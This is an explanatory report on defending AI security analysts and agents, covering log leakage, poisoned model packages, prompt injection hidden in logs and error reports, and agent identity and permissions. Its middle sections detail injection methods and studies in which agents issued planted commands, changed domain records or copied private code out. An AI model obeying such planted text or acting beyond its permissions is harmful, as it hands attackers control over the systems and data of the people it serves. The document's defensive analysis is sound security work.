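Logs are easier to exploit because they may list accounts, machines and software versions directly. Past alerts also show an attacker which activities the SOC detects. If the company sends these records to an outside provider, their secrecy depends on the provider's security too. Sophos has telemetry from more than 625,000 customers, according to its *AI Security 2026* (2026). Such broad coverage helps a provider recognise an attack it has already encountered elsewhere, but also makes the provider a valuable target.

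Before sending logs to a hosted AI analyst, the company should find out how long the provider keeps them, who can read them, and whether it trains models on them. MeriTalk's *NIST Drafts Guide for Using AI in Cyber Framework Assessments* reports that a draft NIST guide from August 2026 gives similar advice for assessing a security programme, and the advice applies equally well here. The company could also replace each account name with a code, using the same code every time so that the AI analyst can still connect that account's sign-ins. Running the model in-house, as Hugging Face did after its break-in, avoids sending the logs out.

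Worrying about model theft can distract a company from these simpler leaks. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), by Google's security consultancy Mandiant, describes an organisation whose leaders wanted protection against model theft and poisoned training data. Its application only called an outside provider's model, so it had no model to steal or training data to poison. Mandiant found that the real weaknesses were often design flaws. In one case, developers had stored chatbot conversations in the browser history, so an attacker could steal them from a user's machine without breaking into the application's servers.

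### Model files, packages and updates

An attacker can also tamper with a detector through its supply chain, the models and software that a company gets from others. For example, a file in Python's pickle format, a common way to save random forests, contains instructions for rebuilding the model, and one of those instructions can run a system command. If an engineer loads a tampered file, the command runs with the engineer's permissions before the model scores any flows. The model may then work normally, so testing its accuracy wouldn't reveal the attack.

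A supplier's model can also contain a backdoor in its learned parameters, without any hidden code. NIST calls designing models that can withstand supply-chain poisoning "a critical open problem."

Attackers can also get in through the packages used to build and run models. In April 2026, attackers compromised versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 of PyTorch Lightning, a popular package for training neural networks, according to Last Week in AI. The compromised versions were on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. Nexus Briefing describes a similar attack on LiteLLM, which connects programs to language models. The attackers added code that stole keys to Amazon, Microsoft and Google cloud accounts.

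Attackers can use stolen credentials to publish more poisoned packages. In a case Mandiant investigated, malware called QUIETVAULT used an AI tool on the victim's machine to find access tokens for GitHub and NPM, where developers store code and publish packages. With a suitable token, an attacker could release a malicious update under the developer's name.

Automatic updates are useful in an emergency, as Cylance's patch showed, but an attacker who controlled them could reach customers just as quickly. Software has to verify that it is connected to the vendor's real server. Tenable's *[R1] Cylance PROTECT Missing SSL Certificate Verification* reports that CylancePROTECT failed to check the certificate that proves a server's identity. An attacker could exploit this ordinary software flaw without fooling the neural network. Cylance confirmed the flaw in March 2018 and planned a patch for 1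 May.

A company that runs its own language model also has to maintain the server software. Last Week in AI describes a flaw in vLLM, a program for running language models, that let attackers take over servers offering video models without having to sign in. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw. A company whose AI analyst reads only text doesn't need video models, so it could have reduced the risk by switching them off until it installed the update.

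### Connectors between models and tools

Language models often reach other software through connectors. Many of these use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models access to tools and data. A connector may hold a credential for the system behind it, so an attacker who exploits the connector may be able to reach that system without influencing the model.

Mandiant's testers exploited a flaw in a chatbot's tool that let them choose where the tool sent a request, and recovered the key it used to search service tickets. An AI analyst might use a similar key to search a company's logs. In another test, they asked an AI agent to list its tools and internal capabilities. Such a list can show an attacker what to target.

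Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* summarises several newer cases from Mandiant's September 2026 report. In February, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal found malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, an AI agent. They looked like ordinary automation packages but contained backdoors and software for stealing information. In March, Mandiant responded to supply-chain attacks linked to the group TeamPCP, which stole credentials for AI services and proprietary AI data. The group also used prompt injection against security scanners built on language models.

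The report also describes a test in which Mandiant got a company's internal AI assistant to copy private code to the testers' own GitHub account. The company had approved GitHub as a destination, so its network controls didn't stop the transfer. Approving only the company's own GitHub account would have been safer than approving the whole site.

These cases show that attackers target AI software, but not that such attacks are common. Mandiant attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to basic human and system failures.

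### Controls and official guidance

Each of the main controls addresses a different part of the problem.

| Control | What it helps prevent | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Signed models | Someone replacing or altering a file after the supplier signs it | A model that was already malicious when the supplier signed it |
| Safe file formats | Hidden commands running when a model loads | A backdoor in the model's numbers |
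| Isolation | Malicious code reaching other machines or credentials | Wrong verdicts |
| Limited output detail | Quick copying through queries | Slow copying, or study of a purchased product |
| Inventories | Delay in finding affected machines | The original compromise |

To sign a model, the supplier calculates a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a private key. The company's software recalculates the fingerprint before loading the model and rejects the file if the result doesn't match the signed fingerprint. For neural networks, the company can also require the safetensors format, which stores the model's numbers but no executable code.

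The detector only needs to receive flows and return scores, so the company can run it without internet access or credentials for other systems. An attacker using a hidden command would then have little to steal and no direct way to send it out.

PromptRiskDB lists three ways to make copying harder: publishing less about the model, obscuring its outputs and limiting queries. NIST cautions that determined attackers with enough resources can get around such limits. If copying a model takes 10,000 queries and each account is capped at 100 a day, an attacker with one account would need 100 days, but an attacker with 20 accounts could finish in five.

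An inventory should include the exact version of every package. A company with such a list could find every machine running PyTorch Lightning 2.6.2 in minutes. Mandiant often found that AI projects had no such list or an outdated one. A company can also allow only package versions it has checked, which would keep out a poisoned release. It then has to approve urgent fixes quickly.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy describes many of these attacks and defences. NIST (2026) released a draft of its successor on 9 November, which focuses on attacks on AI agents. Comments are due by 18 December.

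*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is broader and applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* explains that the draft adds three areas of focus to the framework's existing goals: securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and thwarting attacks that use AI. After the comment period and three working sessions in spring 2026, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* still listed the December 2025 draft as the latest version in mid-November. The profile's new name follows a September 2026 executive order that requires federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

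A NIST workshop report from November 2026 gives more specific advice on inventories. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, the report stresses detailed records of models, data sources, agents, identities and outside dependencies, and identifies a need for contracts that specify when vendors must report incidents. Without such a clause, the example company might not learn of a break-in at its AI provider until an attacker already had the company's logs.

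## Instructions hidden in logs and alerts

The logs an AI analyst reads can contain text written by attackers. If that text includes an instruction, the model may follow it. This is called prompt injection, and it lets an attacker influence the analyst without tampering with the model, its training data or its software.

### What attackers can write in a log

A web server logs every request. The server supplies the time and the network address the request came from. The visitor's software supplies the rest, including the web address it wants, any data entered in a form, and the user agent, a line of text that identifies the browser. A visitor can put almost any text in these fields. Anyone who tries to sign in also chooses the username, even if no such account exists. The defender stores all this text because investigators need to know what an attacker tried.

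Pandey and Bhujang (2026) argue in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that logs differ from the web pages and documents in most research on prompt injection because the attacker doesn't have to get the victim to open anything. The attacker only has to send a request, and the defender's own systems will store the text and pass it to the model. The same request can carry both the attack and an instruction telling the model to ignore it.

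Many other records have the same weakness. IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) lists firewall block logs, IDS alerts, phishing mailboxes, fraud alerts and support tickets. Flow records are much safer because they consist almost entirely of numbers. The invoice thief could have put a sentence in the workstation's log by renaming a file before uploading it, but not in the flow record.

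Attackers forged log entries long before language models existed, often by adding special characters that disrupted the log's format. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues explain in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* that strict formatting doesn't stop prompt injection, because the planted text can be a valid entry.

### From a web request to a wrong verdict

Suppose the example company has a website for customers. An attacker sends the site a request with a database command in the web address, hoping the site will run the command. This is called SQL injection, after the language that many databases use. The attacker also poses as the SOC in the user agent, writing that the request is part of an approved security test.

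The website rejects the request and logs all of it, including the false note. A signature matches the database command and raises an alert. The AI analyst's software then fetches the log entry and adds it to the model's input, below the company's instructions. The model receives both as one sequence of text, so it has to infer from the wording which parts are instructions and which are evidence.

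The AI analyst accepts the note, labels the alert benign and gives "approved security test" as the reason. A hurried person could easily agree. If the AI analyst closes alerts on its own, nobody reads the reason. The attacker can now try other database commands with the same note attached.

### How often planted text works

Pandey and Bhujang tested this kind of attack on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They generated 200 artificial logs for each test, 120 of them malicious, and planted text in one field of every malicious log. The model had to classify each log, summarise it or recommend a response.

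The researchers tried four kinds of planted text: a direct command to the model to ignore its instructions, a message falsely attributed to security staff, a fake end to the log followed by a made-up verdict, and an instruction disguised by labelling it as encoded data.

The researchers tested each kind of text with no defence and with three defences. For marking, they put tags around each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted. Filtering added a program that replaced suspicious phrases. The third defence combined marking with a requirement that the model's output match one of a few prepared answers. Four kinds of text, four levels of defence and three tasks made 48 conditions.

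The table shows how often the two more successful kinds of text worked.

| Planted text and task | No defence | Marking | Marking and filtering | Marking and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False authority, classification | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| False authority, summary | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| False authority, recommendation | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Forged structure, classification | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
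| Forged structure, summary | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Forged structure, recommendation | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
| Average of all four kinds and all tasks | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

Direct overrides never changed a classification, and disguised text failed on every task. The model could therefore recognise these attacks when the planted text was unconvincing, so its ordinary mistakes can't explain the 68%. The disguised text was only a readable instruction with a label in front of it, so its failure is weak evidence about real encoding.

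Summaries were the weakest point. In 96% of cases with no defence, forged structure led the model to leave out the attack, play it down or conclude that it was harmless. One summary described an obvious SQL injection as routine application traffic. The summaries rarely gave an explicit benign label, so a program that checked only for that label would have missed nearly all of these failures.

The averages in the last row make the defences look better than they are, because they include two kinds of text that hardly ever worked. An attacker would choose the other two, which succeed on average about 51% of the time with no defence and 24% with fixed answers.

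Fixed answers had the lowest average but did worse than marking alone on logs containing false claims of authority. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that restricting the model's choices makes it defer more to the claimed authority, but they did not test this. Their margin of error is 7 to 9 percentage points, so the difference between 15% and 33% is probably real, but the one between 15% and 22% may not be.

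These results come from one small model and artificial logs. The model also couldn't search for other records that might have exposed the false note. Pandey and Bhujang give a good reason not to assume that newer models behave the same way. Their simple simulator, built from earlier research, predicted that direct overrides would suppress 92% of detections when there was no defence, but the real figure was zero.

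### From bad advice to commands

A model that can run commands may follow instructions planted in the text it reads. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested this in April with eight models acting as assistants for cloud systems, which are computers and services that a company rents from a provider. The models read logs and error reports and could issue commands to fix problems. The test software intercepted the commands, so none ran.

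Shah wrote 32 attacks and 10 harmless controls. Some attacks were obvious, while others looked like repair instructions from a company manual. Each model faced each attack five times, which made 160 attempts. In one version of the test, the models could investigate and fix problems. In another, they were instructed to report their findings and not fix anything.

| Model | Issued the planted command | Issued any dangerous command | Dangerous commands on harmless logs | Issued the planted command when told only to report |
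|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

The third and fourth columns need to be read together. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands slightly more often on harmless logs than on attacks, so its 15.6% rate on attacks is not good evidence that attackers influenced it. Some of the harmless logs described repairs that staff had already finished, and a model might have repeated them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued dangerous commands on harmless logs, so its 19.4% rate on attacks suggests that the planted text affected its behaviour, even though it never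 issued the exact command the attacker wanted.

Models sometimes noticed an attack but failed to resist it. Sonnet 4.6 detected the planted text in 72% of attempts but still issued dangerous commands of its own in some tests. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro removed a suspicious outside address from a planted command but issued the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system.

Telling the models to do nothing but report almost eliminated the planted commands, except with Llama. But Shah counted only commands, so a model that copied the attacker's "fix" into its report would score 0%, even though an engineer might then run it. Pandey and Bhujang measured the advice and found that it was often wrong, so taking away a model's tools solves only part of the problem.

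The tools in Shah's test accepted any command, which many companies would not allow. Shah also identified dangerous commands by matching patterns and did not check how accurate the patterns were. The differences between the best and worst models are too large for errors in the patterns to explain, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

### False explanations

Planted text can cause harm without giving the model an order. Pasquini and colleagues built an attack on AI agents that keep computer systems running, a use known as AIOps. The attack plants a false explanation for a fault, which leads the model to choose the harmful repair itself.

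In one example, the attacker sends a website a faulty request containing text that blames the error on a compatibility problem and recommends an older version of the database software. The error and the text go into the log. The attacker then requests 100 pages that don't exist, which sets off an alert and causes the agent to investigate. The agent finds the planted explanation and recommends the older version, which has a known security flaw. Once someone installs it, the attacker can break in.

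A reviewer may approve this recommendation because reverting to an older version is a normal repair. The attack also got past filters from Microsoft and Meta. Pasquini and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so their success rates may not apply to newer models.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI agents that run networks and other systems, calls this a direct test of manipulated logs. Much of the other evidence comes from general-purpose agents. The survey warns that none of this evidence estimates how safe such agents are in working companies.

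### Fake error reports

In June 2026, Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* described an attack on coding agents through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. Each website sends its reports with a key that anyone can find in the site's public code. The key can only be used to submit reports, so Sentry treats it as safe to publish.

An attacker uses the key to submit a fake error to Sentry, with a section that looks like Sentry's own repair advice and includes a command. Later, a developer asks a coding agent to fix the latest errors. The agent retrieves the fake report through a connector and runs the command with all the developer's permissions. The command can send the developer's passwords and cloud keys to the attacker.

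Tenet says more than 100 agents acted on its planted errors in controlled tests. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports a success rate of 85% across Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, three popular coding agents. The agents ran the command even when instructed to ignore untrusted data. Sentry blocked one particular piece of text but declined to fix the underlying problem, which it called "technically not defensible."

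Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with usable keys. These organisations would accept a fake report, but they may not all have an agent that would act on it. Tenet sells protection for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

### Blocked requests

In August, Tenet demonstrated an attack closer to a SOC's work at the security conference DEF CON. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes how the attack used Cloudflare, a company whose services include a firewall for websites. The attacker plants text in the user agent of a request that the firewall is sure to block and record. When someone asks an AI agent to review the blocked requests, the agent treats the text as a security finding and changes the company's domain records, which tell browsers and email servers where to connect, to fix the supposed problem. The company's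 web and email traffic can then go to the attacker.

According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, the attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code. The firewall functioned correctly every time, and the attack relied on the log entry that the block created. Monitoring software may not detect the change to the domain records, because the agent makes it with permissions the company gave it.

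Claude Code was running Sonnet 4.6, the same model that never issued a planted command in Shah's 160 attempts. The tools and tasks were different, which may account for some of the gap. Shah also used a fixed set of texts, whereas Tenet had one AI agent refine its attack on another, using each refusal to find wording that the target would accept. Resistance to fixed attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker who has time to practise.

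Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. That figure seems far too high. SecurityWeek says that nearly half of Fortune 500 companies use Cloudflare, but Tenet found only 48 organisations whose setup might be open to the attack, six of them confirmed as Fortune 500 companies.

Neither Shah nor Tenet's Cloudflare test used the newer models from the Splunk competition, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A SOC that wants to use one of those models should test it on the SOC's own logs, with planted text refined against that model.

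### Marking and filtering against a determined attacker

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations tested 12 published defences in this way in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). Ten mainly address prompt injection, and the other two address jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules.

Most of the original developers had tested their defences on fixed lists of attacks and reported that the attacks almost never succeeded. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence. In one method, a language model wrote many versions of the planted text, a program tried each one on the defended model, and the language model then rewrote the most successful ones. The table shows some of the results.

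| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 71% |
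| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the tools the model uses | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. More than 500 people took part in a competition to beat the defences. In a selected set of tasks, at least one person succeeded on each task, while an automated search succeeded on 69% of them.

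An attacker who plants text in the example company's logs has a harder job than Nasr and colleagues, who had plenty of computing power and could see a filter's confidence score when they attacked it. An outsider doesn't see the AI analyst's verdict, but can often pay to use the same language model and practise on it, without knowing the company's exact instructions. The success rates above therefore show how weak the defences are, but they don't predict how often attacks on a particular SOC would succeed.

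Filters have more trouble detecting attacks inside logs. Shah tested the 32 attacks against Microsoft's filter, Google's filter and an open-source one. The Microsoft and open-source filters each caught one attack, and Google's caught none. The filters detected the same attacks when Shah removed the surrounding log text. Amazon's filter did not inspect tool results, so it never examined the logs.

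As with detectors, false alarms limit how strict a filter can be. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful because they are easy to install and stop some unskilled attackers.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned that prompt injection may never be fully removed. SQL injection can be reliably prevented because a program can send its command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database cannot run the text as a command. Today's language models have no equivalent, because the tags that mark a field as untrusted are only more text for the model to interpret.

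### Removing the attacker's text

A company could instead remove the attacker's text before the model reads it. AIOpsShield, a defence by Pasquini and colleagues, does this for computer operations. It uses the regular structure of logs to find and clean the parts that outsiders wrote. The researchers report that it blocked their attacks without making the agent worse at its normal work.

Removing the text visitors typed works for fault diagnosis because an engineer can usually diagnose a fault without it. A security operations centre (SOC) often needs that text. In the SQL injection case, the database command in the web address is the main evidence of the attack, and removing it would leave what looks like an ordinary failed request.

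The company could have software with fixed rules examine the text first and pass only the results to the model. The software might report, for example, that the web address matched a signature for SQL injection and that the user agent was unusually long. This would keep the false note away from the model but would also hide any attack the software didn't recognise. A person could still open the original entry when the results were not enough.

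### Fixed answers and cited evidence

Limiting a model to fixed answers stops planted text from travelling further, although the model can still choose the wrong answer, as Pandey and Bhujang found. In another of Tenet's attacks, Sentry's AI agent read a fake error and repeated the attacker's fix as its own conclusion. A coding agent trusted that conclusion and ran the attacker's command. If Sentry's agent had been able to return only a category and a severity level, it could not have passed the command on.

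Pandey and Bhujang also recommend making the model cite the specific fields that support a benign verdict. They did not test this, and a citation alone would not have helped in the example, because the AI analyst could have cited the false note. The company's software also has to check who wrote the cited field. It could reject any benign verdict that relies on text from the visitor and instead require an entry in the company's own list of approved tests.

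The survey of AI agents recommends checking claims against independent measurements. For instance, if a log entry lists the database as the cause of a fault, the software could check whether the database's response times changed. An attacker would then have to influence both sources. Checking both takes more work than reading one log, and it fails if both sources record text from the same attacker.

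### Keeping log text away from the choice of tools

Another approach is to limit what can happen if planted text fools a model. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents one such system, called CaMeL. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) describes several related arrangements. Both are based on the idea that untrusted text should not determine which actions the software takes.

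The example company could apply this idea with two models. A planning model would see the type of alert and the company's instructions, but no text that an outsider could have written. It would write a list of steps, such as finding the source of the request, checking the list of approved tests and looking for later sign-ins from the same address. A reading model with no tools would then extract facts from the logs, and ordinary software would carry out the steps.

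If a log entry contained an instruction to change the company's domain records, the reading model could not carry it out. Nor could it pass the instruction to the planning model, because its answers would only fill the spaces the plan had left for them, such as a date or an account name. This protection works even if neither model recognises the attack, but it depends on the software that enforces the separation and on the company correctly identifying which text outsiders can write.

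With a fixed plan, the AI analyst can't follow a lead that nobody anticipated. The company could instead let the planning model choose further searches based on simple answers from the reading model, such as whether a sign-in succeeded. An attacker who influenced those answers might then waste the AI analyst's time or steer it away from evidence, but still could not add a new kind of action.

The separation also doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. The reading model could still label the SQL injection an approved test, and the software would close the alert if the plan relied on that answer. The plan should therefore take the answer directly from the list of approved tests, which the attacker can't edit.

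## Giving an AI agent an identity and limited permissions

If planted text fools an AI agent, the damage depends on what the agent's account allows it to do. An agent that can only read logs may give a bad verdict, but one signed in as a domain administrator could lock everyone out of the company's network.

Suppose the example company turns its AI analyst into an agent by letting it request the isolation of workstations. The agent needs a way to prove its identity (authentication), and the company has to decide what that identity may do (authorisation).

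### Four ways to give an agent access

The table compares four arrangements and two kinds of attacker. A thief copies the agent's credential and uses it from another machine. A hijacker steers the running agent, for example through prompt injection, without stealing the credential.

| Arrangement | What the audit log shows | What a thief gains | What a hijacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed human account | The employee's name, whether the employee or the agent acted | Everything the employee can do, until someone changes the password | Everything the employee can do |
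| Shared service account | An account name that several programs use | The combined permissions of all those programs | The same combined permissions |
| Own identity, standing privilege | The agent's name | The power to isolate any workstation, until someone withdraws the credential | The power to isolate any workstation at any time |
| Own identity, permission for one task | The agent's name, the task and the alert behind it | One action on one workstation for a few minutes | Only the actions that the company's policy approves |

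Letting an agent use an employee's account is the quickest arrangement to set up. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, describes employees giving agents their work credentials as a common pattern. The same thing happens when someone runs an agent on their computer under their own account. If the agent isolates the wrong machine, the log records the action under the employee's name. The agent's activity also becomes part of the employee's behavioural profile, so someone who later steals the account may look less unusual.

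A service account belongs to software instead of a person. If a company's backup program and AI agent share one, the agent can read every file the backup program can. After a suspected theft, the company can't disable the account without also stopping its backups.

Giving the agent its own identity solves both problems, but if it has standing privilege, meaning its permissions are always active, a stolen credential works at any time. Many agents use an API key, a fixed string that a program sends with each request. NIST warns that anyone who obtains such a key can use it, and that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

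An agent usually gets short-lived permission through a token, a piece of data that allows certain actions until it expires. If the company isolates 200 workstations a year and issues a five-minute token each time, the agent has permission to isolate machines during less than 17 hours of the year instead of all 8,760.

The agent still needs a lasting secret to request these tokens, and a thief who copied that secret could request them too. The company can keep the secret in hardware that never releases it. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) requires the agent to use a private key each time it presents a token, so a stolen token is useless without the key.

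A vendor's survey of 200 security chiefs, reported in an iTnews article, found that 86% don't enforce access policies for AI identities and only 5% (ten people) think they could contain a compromised agent. The survey measured their confidence and didn't test how well they could contain one. The article promotes the vendor's material on managing privileged accounts. It also describes a third figure, 17%, inconsistently, both as the share that govern at least half of their AI identities like human users and simply as the share that govern AI identities like human ones.

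### The confused deputy

A user can sometimes get a trusted program to do something the user has no permission to do. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a "nearly true" case from the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns code into a form a computer can run, collected statistics on its use. Staff gave it permission to write files in its own directory so it could store these statistics, but that directory also held the billing file. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. That user didn't have permission to change the file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

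Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sets of permissions, one from Tymshare and one from the user. The compiler had no way to specify which set it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between them, but some programs soon needed more than two sets.

Hardy's solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user without a capability for the billing file could not give one to the compiler.

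Mandiant testers exploited a similar weakness when they got an AI assistant to copy a company's private code to their own account on GitHub, an approved site. According to Help Net Security, they presented the task to the assistant as part of an authorised security test and gave it a token for their repository.

Capabilities alone would not have prevented this, because the testers were entitled to let the assistant write to their own repository. The harm came from combining that permission with the assistant's permission to read internal code.

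*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, proves that capabilities differ fundamentally from conventional access control. It also formally defines freedom from confused deputy attacks and relates it to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted input can influence protected data.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, describes a hypothetical software-update agent. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to.

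The agent's software could prevent this by allowing an action only if both the employee and the agent have permission for it. The same rule should block any instruction an outsider hides in a log, since the outsider has no permissions. But the software would have to trace the resulting request to the log, and a language model can't reliably identify which part of its input led to an action.

### One request, step by step

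At 2:56 on the morning of the invoice theft, the agent sends a policy service a request to isolate workstation 114, citing alert 5521. The policy service is ordinary software with fixed rules, running on a separate machine.

The policy service first checks the request's digital signature against a registry of approved agents. It confirms that this agent may request isolation and that workstation 114 isn't on the list of protected machines. It also checks that the response tool has not reached its limit of 20 isolations an hour.

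The service looks up alert 5521 in the detector's records rather than relying on the agent's description. The alert concerns workstation 114 and is less than half an hour old. The sign-in log shows that someone used the workstation's account from an unfamiliar location. This evidence satisfies the company's rule, so the service issues a signed token.

| Part of the token | Value |
|---|---|
| Agent | The company's AI analyst |
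| Action | Isolate |
| Target | Workstation 114 |
| Reason | Alert 5521 |
| Valid | Once, between 2:56 and 3:01 |
| Accepted by | The response tool only |

The agent passes the token to the response tool, which checks it and isolates the workstation. The policy service and the response tool record the action on a log server that the agent can't write to. The token expires at 3:01, but the workstation stays isolated. The company might allow only people to reconnect it, because an attacker who hijacked the agent could do more harm by reconnecting an infected machine than by isolating a healthy one.

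If a planted note had led the agent to try to isolate the payroll department's workstations, the policy service would have found no alerts for them and refused the request. The company should investigate such a refusal, because it may be the first sign of a hijacked agent. But if the note had led the agent to dismiss the invoice alert, the agent would have made no request for the policy service to check.

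### How the policy check can fail

A short-lived token can still grant too much access. If it allowed the agent to isolate any workstation, and the response tool took one second per workstation and had no limit of its own, someone who stole the token could take 300 workstations offline in five minutes. NIST warns that modern authorisation systems don't automatically solve this problem, because broad role-based permissions are common and tend to accumulate.

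Software may also save an approval and reuse it without checking again. In another invented example from the six agencies, a customer-support agent gets broad access when it starts up. An attacker later compromises the agent's scheduling software, and the agent uses the saved approval to reach sensitive account functions.

Even a five-minute token carries some of this risk. If an analyst closed alert 5521 as a false alarm at 2:58, the token would still work until 3:01 unless the response tool checked again. More frequent checks make the company more dependent on the policy service. The agencies recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, so an attacker who disabled the service could stop automatic containment. The night shift therefore needs another way to isolate a machine.

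An agent may delegate part of its work to a second agent, which may delegate to a third. If each passes on the same access token, the third agent gets all the permissions the first one had. Each handover should narrow the permissions. For instance, an agent with ten minutes' access to the accounts department's logs could give its helper five minutes' access to the logs from workstation 114. The audit log should record the whole chain of delegation, or it may show only that the helper read those logs.

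**A fixed policy can't detect intent.** An attacker can get a workstation isolated by triggering a real alert on it, even if every check works correctly. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. Asking the agent to explain itself is a weak safeguard, because planted text can influence the explanation as well as the action.

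A series of permitted actions can also add up to harm. Help Net Security describes an accounting agent that got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 calls to an outside service in less than an hour, running up about $50,000 in charges with no attacker involved. A policy that checked each call separately might have allowed all of them, so the company also needed a limit on the total.

People who have to approve every request an agent makes can get into the habit of clicking "allow" without reading. NIST compares this with attacks in which someone who has stolen a password sends repeated sign-in prompts until the victim approves one. Some AI providers are working on "flight plans", in which a person approves a set of actions in advance. In the example, an analyst could approve a plan for the agent to search the logs and isolate workstation 114 if it finds evidence of theft, but the agent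 would still have to ask before disabling an account.

### Technical controls from the six agencies

The six agencies recommend that organisations limit agents to low-risk tasks and set detailed controls on their permissions. Each agent should have a cryptographic identity, with keys or certificates that no other agent shares. When an agent connects to a service or another agent, both sides should prove their identity.

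Organisations should keep a registry of approved agents and deny access to any agent or key that isn't in it. They should also regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running. At the example company, this might reveal an unapproved agent an employee installed, or a valid key for an agent the company stopped using months ago.

The agencies recommend checking an agent's identity and permissions on every request. For high-impact actions, the agent should receive its credential only when the credential is needed. It should also have to prove that it is running the expected code, a process called attestation. Attestation can detect changes to the agent's software but not prompt injection, which leaves the software unchanged.

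The agencies suggest separating duties among roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". In the example, a reader could search logs that contain attackers' text but could not isolate a machine. An actuator could isolate machines but never see the raw logs, and an orchestrator would coordinate the two. As with separate planning and reading models, this separation helps only if the reader passes on limited facts, such as a machine name and an alert number.

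The agencies recommend that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. Approval from several agents may add little protection if they all use the same language model, because the same planted text may work on each of them.

Agents should not be able to change their own privileges. They should delegate their permissions only with approval, or with a set expiry time and a record of who granted what. The company also has to prevent an agent from gaining permissions indirectly, for example by editing the registry, changing the policy service's rules or resetting an administrator's password.

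The agencies also recommend denying agents write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. The log server still has to record some text that agents produce, such as the reason for a request. Another AI analyst that reads this text should treat it as untrusted.

The agencies don't support these recommendations with test results, and their scenarios are invented. Many of the controls come from long experience with human and software accounts. The agencies warn that methods for evaluating agents are still developing and that standards are immature.

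### Standards for agent identity

The company could build much of its request system from existing standards. The table lists some that NIST has identified as relevant, though several are still developing.

| Standard | What it does | Use in the example |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Gives a running program a cryptographic identity | Proves which agent made the request |
| OAuth 2.0 | Issues tokens with limited permissions | Provides the five-minute token |
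| Rich Authorization Requests | Describes a permission in detail | Limits the token to workstation 114 |
| DPoP | Links a token to a private key | Stops a thief from using a copied token |
| AuthZEN | Provides a common way to query a policy service | Carries the request for a decision |
| Transaction Tokens | Pass authorisation details along a chain | Help narrow permissions at each handover |
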